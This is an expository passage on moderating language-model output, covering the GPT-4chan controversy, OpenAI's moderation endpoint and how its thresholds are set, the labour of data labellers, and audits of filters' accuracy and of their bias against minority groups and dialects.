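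Andrey Kurenkov gives the fullest account of the GPT-4chan bots in *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy*, published by The Gradient in 2022. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 within 24 hours, about one every six seconds. Nobody reviewed the posts before they appeared, and checking a single day's posts at 20 seconds each would have taken ten full-time reviewers. The board's users eventually concluded from the number of posts that a bot was writing them.

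On June 3, 2022, after his bots had already run on a public forum, Kilcher published a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. In the model card, he predicted hate speech and strongly advised against using the model in the real world unless its behaviour was well understood and its use strictly limited.

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the company had no way yet to restrict access to a model. Its engineers hurried to build one and had it working by June 7. Soon afterwards the company disabled access altogether. People had already downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. According to Fortune (2022), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and wrote that the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out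 of it.

Kilcher called the project a prank with little effect, since users of that board expect bots and foul language. He asked his critics for a concrete example of harm, or at least of a likely harm that someone could not have caused with GPT-2 or plain GPT-J. He had not released the code for the bots, and he argued that most websites would block such automatic posting. Others thought the project drew useful attention to what such models could do. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected to a mass letter of condemnation against one independent researcher.

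Two Stanford professors, Liang and Reich (2022), wrote that letter, *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan*. They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic text, for example to detect abuse, but condemned Kilcher for posting deceptively and without a good reason. The letter had 360 signatures by July 5. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, wrote that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment.

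When Kilcher demanded an example of harm from GPT-4chan's release, Kurenkov replied that this was like publishing a kit for making malicious software and pointing out days later that nobody had yet reported damage. The release saved a would-be abuser the work of training a model. Kurenkov added in The Gradient that Kilcher could have kept the model's research value by asking interested researchers to email him for a copy.

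Kurenkov's argument is stronger. Kilcher is right that GPT-2 was already public, which limited the extra risk, but that does not justify posting 30,000 messages to people who had not agreed to take part.

The case also weakens part of EleutherAI's argument for release. Kilcher was one person working outside any institution, not a well-funded organisation that could have built its own model. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, cites a critic's charge that Kilcher chose GPT-J because OpenAI would have banned him for trying the same thing with GPT-3. EleutherAI could reply that a prank on 4chan is part of the small amount of harm its argument allows for.

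GPT-4chan is a limited test of human review, though. Kilcher set out to produce abuse, so his conduct is weak evidence of what happens when a small company means to check its output but runs short of time. Most of the abuse presumably came from his additional training, since GPT-J had been trained on a much milder mixture. An output filter supplied with the model would not have stopped him either, because he could have left it out. A developer can cut off a user only if the model stays on the developer's servers. Even the stricter wording that EleutherAI added nine months later would not have clearly prohibited the project, since GPT-4chan was a fine-tuned model.

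### A moderation model from the same family

Other developers trained GPT-J further to make its output more manageable. In March 2023 the software company Databricks trained it on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. *24th March 2023* (Willison, 2023) relays the company's finding that GPT-J had been very hard to interact with and became much more like ChatGPT after this training. The training was meant to make GPT-J follow instructions, which does not guarantee that its answers will be inoffensive.

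To address offensive text, the company Together trained GPT-JT, its descendant of GPT-J, further to judge conversations. Together's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1* describes the result, an output filter that runs alongside a chatbot and reads both the user's question and the chatbot's answer. The filter assigns one of five labels, from "casual" through three degrees of caution to "needs intervention". If the label is "needs intervention", the filter replaces the chatbot's answer with a notice that the system could not answer the request.

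Together's examples include a message about calling in sick, labeled "casual", and a complaint about hating a job, labeled "possibly needs caution". Another message jokingly alludes to a white-supremacist website without using a slur, and its expected label is "needs caution". The reply agrees and proposes that "we should do something about these people", which needs intervention. Out of context, "these people" could refer to almost anyone, so the reply's label depends on the earlier message. Perspective scores one short text at a time, so it would have scored the reply without that context.

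Together warns that the model may produce false positives and false negatives, but the model's card gives no recall or precision figures. An operator can't tell from the card how much offensive text would get through, or how often the filter would interrupt a harmless conversation.

The extra model has about as many parameters as GPT-J, so running both takes roughly twice the memory. That may still be much cheaper than paying people to read every answer, and the model is fast enough for live chat. But like the advice in GPT-J's card, it protects readers only if the operator chooses to use it.

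## OpenAI's moderation system: an automatic filter supplied with the model

EleutherAI could only advise GPT-J's users, because it had given them the parameters. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters on its own servers, and from June 2020 outside developers sent prompts to the model over the internet and received text in return. OpenAI could therefore supply an automatic filter with the model and require developers to use it as a condition of access. It rebuilt the filter in 2022 and 2024, and in 2025 it published two filters that anyone can download.

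### The first filter for GPT-3

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admits that it removed toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it at first regarded the model as an internal research project. The original GPT-3 was also a raw model, not trained to decline requests. An output filter was therefore the main protection for users of any product built on it.

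The filter was also a language model. A developer's program sent it text followed by the word "Label", and it predicted a single token: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. OpenAI had built it to "err on the side of caution", a staff member wrote in *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. A rule quoted in another thread, *Applying the content filter*, required developers to use the filter to keep unsafe text from their users.

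The filter also gave the natural logarithm of its probability for each label, and OpenAI set a threshold of −0.355 for label 2, "unsafe". Since e^−0.355 is about 0.70, the developer's program accepted that label only if its probability was at least about 70%. Otherwise the program used the more probable of labels 0 and 1.

A developer reported in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe* that the filter had rejected a list of animals such as bee, mouse and duck. The probability of label 2 was 70.2%, just above the threshold. OpenAI's first reply reversed the rule and told the developer that the text was acceptable. A program with the same error would have blocked doubtful cases and published the text most likely to be unsafe. Another user pointed out the mistake.

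The filter also flagged harmless text in other languages. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, a Romanian developer whose text had been flagged pointed out that the Romanian word for "how" is spelled like an English sexual term.

In November 2021, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers without a waiting list but banned adult content altogether, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones (OpenAI, 2021). Writers of legitimate erotic fiction lost access because of this weakness in the filter. Earlier that year, private fiction had caused a dispute at AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3.

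### Building the 2022 filter

In August 2022 OpenAI replaced this filter with the moderation endpoint, an internet address where a program can send text and get scores back. According to the announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), the endpoint was free for text from OpenAI's own models and excluded text from anyone else's. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how they built it.

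OpenAI began with a taxonomy of five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence). The definitions also cover acceptable text, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted for comment. The taxonomy has no category for profanity, so the filter may not flag a crude sentence that targets nobody.

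People then labelled examples. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made labellers rely on their own judgement, which produced inconsistent labels and a less reliable model. They held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Checking labellers' accuracy on a random sample would have revealed little, because only 0.17% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic was hateful, and a labeller who marked everything as harmless would have been right 99.8% of the time. Auditors instead checked ten texts per category that labellers had marked as offensive, and ten that the model had rated as probably offensive.

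This rarity also makes random labelling inefficient. At a rate of 0.17%, people would have to read about 59,000 texts to find 100 hateful ones. Markov and colleagues therefore used the current version of the filter to choose most of the texts for labelling, picking some with high scores and others with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain. They chose the rest at random so that the sample still represented ordinary traffic. The proportion of hateful texts in the selection rose to 3.09%, so people would have to read only about 3,200 to find 100. The researchers retrained the filter on the new labels and repeated the process.

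They measured the result by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, which is roughly the filter's average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 100%. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that gives out scores at random gets only the share of offensive text in the test. On a test drawn from OpenAI's real traffic, the training data made a large difference:

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
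|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 artificial examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled texts from customers | 0.843 | 0.621 |

The customers' texts contributed far more than the artificial ones. A developer without a large service would struggle to collect such data, which is a good reason to use somebody else's filter.

The artificial examples were also meant to reduce bias. An early version of the filter rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, because the words appeared so often in abusive training text. The researchers wrote template sentences that made the same unkind remark about a group of people and about an object such as a blanket, and labelled only the remarks about people as hateful. This reduced the bias, but the word "gay" could still raise the score for hate, and "her" the score for sexual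 content.

### From a score to a decision

The finished filter is a small GPT model that scores each text from 0 to 1 in every category. Someone must then choose a threshold. For example, a service might produce 100,000 answers a day, of which 170 are hateful, the same share as in OpenAI's random sample. Suppose 100 answers score about 0.9, and 90 of them are hateful. Another 80 score about 0.5, 40 of them hateful, and 300 score about 0.1, 30 of them hateful. The remaining 99,520 score close to zero and include the last 10 hateful answers.

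| Threshold | Answers blocked | Hateful answers missed | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 53% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 180 | 40 | 50 | 76% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 480 | 10 | 320 | 94% | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 catches 40 more hateful answers and blocks 40 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.05 catches another 30 hateful answers but blocks another 270 harmless ones, or nine for every hateful one. The second change is worthwhile only if missing a hateful answer does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, which may well be true of a homework helper for children.

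More generally, let s be the probability that an answer is offensive, M the cost of missing an offence and F the cost of a false positive. Blocking the answer is the better choice when sM is greater than (1 − s)F, so the best threshold is

F / (F + M)

The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities. OpenAI reports in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that its current filter's scores are closer to true probabilities than the old filter's were. But a score that is right for one mixture of texts will be wrong for another, as with Perspective, so developers still need to test a threshold on their own traffic.

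Developers can also use OpenAI's ready-made flags. In a sample result from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

In the last step, the developer's program can block a flagged answer, pass it to a person or ask the model for another. OpenAI advises against treating the scores "as an automatic blocking decision". Its *Safety best practices* recommend that a person review outputs "wherever possible" before use, much as GPT-J's model card does, so OpenAI itself regards the filter as incomplete.

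A developer can now request the scores together with the answer. The scores do not block the answer, so the developer's program has to check them before it displays the text. Many chatbots show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but the scores arrive only when the answer is complete, so the user may read offensive text before the program can check it.

### Accuracy by category and language

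The table's AUPRC values for Perspective and the first moderation endpoint come from Markov and colleagues. The values for the current filter, which dates from September 2024, come from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

| Category | Perspective | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
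| Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Self-harm | – | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content involving minors | – | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hateful threats | – | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Graphic violence | – | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The current filter has 13 categories. Its weakest result is 0.64, for harassment that includes threats. Sexual content is the easiest to detect, perhaps because it has a distinctive vocabulary, while hate and harassment often depend on who is speaking about whom.

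The comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective, because Markov and colleagues tested both systems on texts labelled by OpenAI's definitions, and Perspective has no exact equivalent for harassment or sexual content. On Jigsaw's own collection of toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's filter 0.93. On two collections of hate speech that neither company had labelled, OpenAI's filter scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than Perspective. The two OpenAI columns are not strictly comparable either, because the company has revised its categories since 2022. The small falls for sexual content and hate may not be meaningful, but the gains for harassment and graphic violence are probably too large to result from the new definitions alone.

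In 2022, only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not tested the filter rigorously in those languages. OpenAI gave the 2024 version a deliberately difficult test in 40 languages. The average result was 42% better than the old filter's, and in ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Indonesian, the new filter did better than the old one had in English.

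AUPRC improved most in Telugu (6.4 times the old score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). Because AUPRC cannot exceed 1, the old filter must have scored below 0.16 in Telugu and below 0.22 in Marathi. For two years, the filter therefore gave developers with users in these languages very little protection on hard cases.

### The filter and the model's own refusals

Because of post-training, OpenAI's newer models also decline some requests themselves. The same parameters could produce either a refusal or an offensive answer, but the filter is a separate model, so it can catch an answer that the chat model should have declined to give.

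The filter sometimes flags a refusal, because a polite refusal to write something hateful still discusses hate. A developer who counted every flag as an offensive answer would therefore overestimate the problem. The filter may also miss a larger share of offensive answers than its test results suggest, because post-training removes mostly the blatant ones and those that remain are likely to be subtler than average.

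OpenAI runs an internal version of the filter on prompts and answers in ChatGPT, as it explains in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Developers who build on its models can choose whether to use the public version. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lets all its customers adjust the thresholds but requires approval before they switch a filter off. Microsoft's arrangement protects the public better when a developer is careless, because the filter is on by default.

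### The people who label the text

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, for workers in Kenya to label. Perrigo (2023) investigated the project for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI confirmed that the labels had contributed to a toxic-text detector that it later built into ChatGPT. Markov and colleagues thank their data workers but don't name the companies that employed them, so it is unclear how much of Sama's work went into the moderation endpoint.

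About three dozen people worked in three teams, on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama disputes much of what the workers told Perrigo:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions at any time |

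OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker who handled 250 passages in a shift had about two minutes for each, while one who handled 70 had nearly eight.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty.

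Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. In a separate project, Sama had begun collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and a billing document listed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after that project began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images or opened the files. Workers said managers had also blamed the cancellation on an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

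Sama was due to stop all text labelling and content moderation by March 2023. Columbia Journalism Review credits the Facebook investigation with prompting a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful union vote. Both concerned Facebook's moderators, but some of OpenAI's labellers also spoke out, including Richard Mathenge, whom TIME later named in an article about the project.

Companies prefer labelling to reviewing because they pay for the labels once, and the filter trained on them can check any number of answers. Sama's three contracts were worth about $200,000, and OpenAI did not pay the full amount. At $12.50 an hour and 20 seconds per answer, human review of a million answers would cost about $69,000. For a service that produces a million answers a day, $200,000 would therefore cover less than three days of review.

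Letting the filter choose which texts people label makes labelling more efficient, but it also makes the work much more disturbing, which the totals don't reflect. When Markov and colleagues used this method, about 40% of the chosen texts were offensive, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

OpenAI has since shifted some of this work to its models. Semafor reported in August 2023 that the company was using its most advanced model to enforce its content rules. OpenAI says this reduces human moderators' exposure to abusive material.

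### Filters that apply a written policy

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two filter models that OpenAI published in October 2025. An operator supplies a written policy and a text. The model reasons step by step about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict, and the operator can read the reasoning. To change the rules, the operator edits the policy. A conventional filter has to infer the rules from labelled examples, so changing them requires new labels and more training.

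The same model could therefore serve both a homework helper and a fiction site, which partly addresses EleutherAI's argument that users should choose the standard.

According to OpenAI, a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, an internal model of this kind and related checks used up to 16% of the total computing power.

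The company reduces that cost by running a fast filter first. In the earlier example, a fast filter with a threshold of 0.05 would send only 480 of the 100,000 answers to the slow model, which could then release many of the 320 false positives. The 10 hateful answers that the fast filter missed would still reach users.

Human judgement is still part of the system, because OpenAI trained the internal model by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts. In OpenAI's tests, the public models performed well, but their results were close to those of its other models. The public models scored slightly higher than the others on the 2022 test set and slightly lower on ToxicChat, a collection of questions that users had put to a chatbot.

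Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, also takes its definitions from the prompt. It labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and outputs the category without giving reasons. This makes it faster than gpt-oss-safeguard, but its mistakes are harder to correct.

### What a developer gains and gives up

OpenAI's hosted filter is free within usage limits, and a developer can add it with a few lines of code. Inworld, which makes virtual characters, uses it to keep them suitable for their audiences, and Grammarly uses it in its writing assistant. A small company benefits from labels it could not afford to collect, and users of different products get roughly the same standard of moderation.

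OpenAI sets the standard that its filter applies. A developer can change the thresholds or ignore a category, but cannot redefine hate or add a score for profanity. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data comes from an American context and that they designed the categories to fit it. This matters more for insults than for graphic violence, because the force of an insult varies a great deal between communities.

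OpenAI already has any text that its own models produce for a developer. But a developer who runs GPT-J privately and sends its output to OpenAI for checking discloses text that would otherwise stay on the developer's own computers. *Openai data retention policy* quotes a policy under which OpenAI may keep such text for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI will keep nothing. Even for them, OpenAI reserves the right to store flagged text from certain models and have people read it, in cases of severe risk and after written notice.

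The developer also depends on OpenAI's decisions about the product. The company plans to keep upgrading the filter and warns that rules based on particular scores may need adjusting, since a threshold that works now could block too much after an upgrade. A free service can also be shut down, as Perspective's closure shows.

With an open filter such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, the text never has to leave the operator's computers. The operator has to pay for the hardware, but can keep one version of the filter for as long as it works, so a tested threshold stays valid. The operator can also rewrite the filter's definitions, but then has to measure its accuracy under the new ones, either by testing it or with the help of independent audits. An open filter also suits a raw model like GPT-J, whose output doesn't have to pass through its developer's servers.

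## Automatic filters and human judges compared on the same text

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven filters on the same web sentences and asked two people which sentences they would remove. The two people would have kept about nine-tenths of the sentences the filters flagged.

### Seven filters and two judges

The sentences came from about 103,000 English pages in Common Crawl and mentioned people's gender or region of origin. Four of the filters were corpus filters: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, a toxicity classifier from the makers of the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. The other three were output filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge.

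Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. The researchers asked them "Would you remove this document?" and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it, rather than whether a sentence was toxic. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the corpus filters flagged and 91.3% of what the output filters flagged. Judged by their verdicts, precision on this sample would be 11.5% for the corpus filters and 8.7% for the output filters. For example, they kept a remark about how the public received a Black singer in the early 1970s, and a description of how to examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged.

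Precision in ordinary use is probably higher, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The output filters also flag more than offensive text. Among sentences that no corpus filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy.

The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but if each of them kept about 83% of the sentences, they would agree on 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46. With only two judges, disagreements also couldn't be settled by majority vote.

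The question the students answered suits a corpus better than a chatbot. All three output filters flagged an advertisement for escorts in an Indian city, but the students argued for keeping it because removal would make sex workers less visible. That is a defensible reason to leave the text in a corpus, but the operator of a homework helper would want an output filter to block it. The audit also used sentences from the web, so it doesn't show how the filters handle a model's writing. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate speech detectors did worse on text from newer language models. The audit is good evidence that filters flag a lot of text that a careful reader would keep, but its 91.3% figure is not an error rate for chatbot output.

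The corpus filters may also have missed offensive text. All four let through 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge assigned to its category for toxicity and harmful representation.

### Flag rates for different groups

Most of the filters flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people (those who are not transgender).

| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
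|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |

HateBERT flagged almost nothing in either group. The sexual word list and all three output filters also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

These rates are far too high to describe ordinary web text. The output filters flagged only about 1.5% to 4% of the sentences that no corpus filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated the group rates on sentences that at least one corpus filter had flagged. But in that case the four corpus filters' rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100%, and they add up to only 77%. It is therefore unclear exactly which sentences the rates in the table were calculated on.

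The audit compares how often filters flagged text mentioning each group, not how often they were wrong, so part of the gap could come from pornographic pages that use words for transgender people. But four filters built in different ways all showed a gap in the same direction, so an operator has good reason to test for this bias.

The most extreme figures are for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned the region or its people, compared with 26.2% for other regions, and the sexual word list flagged 99.3%. Stranisci and colleagues state only that each region had at least 50 sentences, but their other results imply at least about 445 for Central America. The slur list flagged 0.2% of those sentences and HateBERT 0.4%, and a smaller sample could not produce both percentages.

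A sample of that size makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the choice of pages could still explain the result. The word list flagged 99.3% of these sentences, so nearly all of them contained sexual vocabulary, which ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama does not. A few repetitive pornographic sites could have supplied several hundred such sentences, and the audit's margins of error treat every sentence as independent. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how filters treat Central Americans in general.

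### When lower scores stop meaning less abuse

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings before and after filtering. The researchers, at DeepMind, used a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4, a cleaned web corpus. One remedy was a corpus filter that removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.05. Another was an output filter that had the model generate up to four continuations and took the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly clean, or the least toxic if none passed. The researchers measured toxicity probability with RealToxicityPrompts, as in the tests of GPT-2.

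| Remedy | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strict corpus filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations for every version of the model. The raters also found less toxicity after filtering, so the remedies worked. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, they judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the filtering became stronger. After the strongest filtering, most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false positives.

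Filtering can lower a classifier's precision by removing a larger share of the toxic texts than of the harmless ones it mistakes for toxic. Suppose the classifier flags 120 texts from an unfiltered model, of which 100 are toxic and 20 are harmless. Its precision is 83%. If filtering removes 95 of the toxic texts but only 5 of the harmless ones, 5 toxic and 15 harmless texts remain, and precision falls to 25%. Perspective agreed with people on 80% of GPT-2's texts in the 2020 study, but a classifier that is adequate for an unfiltered model can be unreliable for a heavily filtered one.

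Many of the remaining false positives mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the strictly filtered corpus. A developer who kept filtering to lower the score might remove little except harmless mentions of gay people.

The strict corpus filter also discarded 78% of the documents, and the model trained on the rest predicted web text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Filtering worsened its predictions more for text about actresses than for text about actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

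The automatic scores were also misleading about dialect. After strict corpus filtering, prompts in African-American English had a toxicity probability of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the other tweets. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Damage to minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured how detoxification changed GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. The steering method PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English associated with white Americans, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

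Stronger steering widened the gap. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the other dialect. With GeDi, a method that uses a second model to adjust each token, the ratio reached almost 400 at the strongest setting. Nobody would use a model this bad, but the same trend appeared with every steering method at milder settings.

Xu and colleagues also gave the models 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. The detoxified models' continuations were less toxic but often less fluent, and they strayed from the topic more after prompts in African-American English. This was true even when the researchers left the model unchanged and chose the least toxic of ten finished texts, much as an output filter does. Some of the general decline probably arose because the filters had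 been trained on news-site comments, while the test used tweets.

The researchers trace the bias to human labels. Many crowdworkers don't know African-American English well and mark harmless sentences in it as toxic. Classifiers also learn to link minority groups with abuse, as OpenAI's early filter did. Replacing the filter with human reviewers helps only if they know the dialect, because reviewers who don't would also mark harmless sentences as toxic.

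### What filters do better than people

Even trained reviewers often disagree. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Agreement beyond chance was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. By contrast, a fixed version of a conventional filter gives the same text the same score every time.

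Automatic filters disagree with one another. A University of Pennsylvania study described in Dominican Republic Post's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026) found that seven automatic systems gave very different scores to the same hate speech. OpenAI's filter scored many kinds of hate speech less than half as high as some of the others did. An operator who switches suppliers may therefore unintentionally change what counts as offensive.

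People also lose concentration when they read thousands of mostly harmless texts. To guard against this, Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples of hate speech, scams or adult content in each batch of 2,500 tweets. Annotators who missed any of them had to redo the whole batch.

Some of the work is also distressing, as the Kenyan labellers' accounts showed. Welbl and colleagues let their raters split their time with other tasks or decline the work, and some declined. In March 2026, according to RTÉ, Meta said it would give machines more of the "repetitive reviews of graphic content", while people would still make judgements.

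Filters are also much cheaper. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared professional reviewers with language models on 1,500 social media videos. The reviewers cost $974 and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98. The best models scored 0.91, and the cheaper of them cost $28. The comparison favours the reviewers because their own labels, checked in part by a senior colleague, served as the correct answers. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that screens videos for advertisers, and the categories were drugs, violence and children's content, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of checking offensive text.

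### Language models as moderators

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several general-purpose models the written policy of the social network Bluesky and 1,000 random posts, some with images. Human annotators had judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe, with a kappa of 0.81.

| Moderator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
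| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Bluesky labels sexual and graphic posts automatically and leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators. In the random sample, every post it labelled was unsafe, but it missed most of the other unsafe posts. The models found five times as many unsafe posts but also flagged some safe ones. The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so finding or missing one more would change recall by nearly four percentage points.

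The models flagged roughly half as many posts when the researchers added each banned category's scope and exceptions to its short definition. Llama Guard gained little from these detailed rules. Its F1 score was 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model from which Meta had built it. Operators should therefore test a special-purpose filter before relying on it to follow a new policy.

Meta has gone further than most companies in replacing human reviewers with automated systems. In November 2026 it said its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Staff quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) called the change a mess. They said the systems misread nuance, especially outside English, and that users now struggle to reach anyone who can correct a mistake. Both accounts could be true, since average performance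 can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. Meta still reserves some decisions for people, including appeals over disabled accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*.

### Filtering first and reviewing the rest

An operator can also use a filter to choose which answers people review. Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers a day, 2% of them offensive, and its filter has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. The filter catches 1,800 of the 2,000 offensive answers and misses 200. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 acceptable ones, for a total of 6,700 flags and a precision of 27%.

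At ten seconds per answer, reading everything would take about 35 full-time reviewers a total of 278 hours a day. Reading only the flagged answers takes 19 hours a day, which three people can manage. The reviewers also release the 4,900 acceptable answers that the filter alone would have blocked.

If s is the share of offensive answers, r the recall and f the share of acceptable answers that the filter wrongly flags, then

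precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the results for different shares are:

| Offensive share | Flagged | Precision | Missed | Hours to read flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 5,017 | 0.4% | 2 | 14 |
| 0.2% | 5,170 | 3.5% | 20 | 14 |
| 2% | 6,700 | 27% | 200 | 19 |
| 10% | 13,500 | 67% | 1,000 | 38 |

As the model improves, the reviewers' work hardly shrinks, because most of what they read is false positives. When 0.02% of answers are offensive, reviewers read about 280 answers for every offensive one, and such long runs of harmless text make lapses more likely. Reducing false positives saves much more time. When 2% of answers are offensive, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers instead of 5% would cut the reading time from 19 hours to 8.

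Ten seconds is also an optimistic estimate. In a simulation of this design for Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues assumed that three moderators would check each tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour. At that pace, the 6,700 flagged answers would take 201 hours of work, and all 100,000 would take 3,000 hours.

The data came from real traffic, where 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No classifier combined high precision with high recall, but their rankings were useful, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Many of the false positives near the top were crude insults that did not target a protected group, and a filter for offensive text in general would be right to flag them.

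With the staff Twitter had reported, the simulated system prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was money for reviewers. That is a reasonable reading for a large platform, but a small developer may not have the money.

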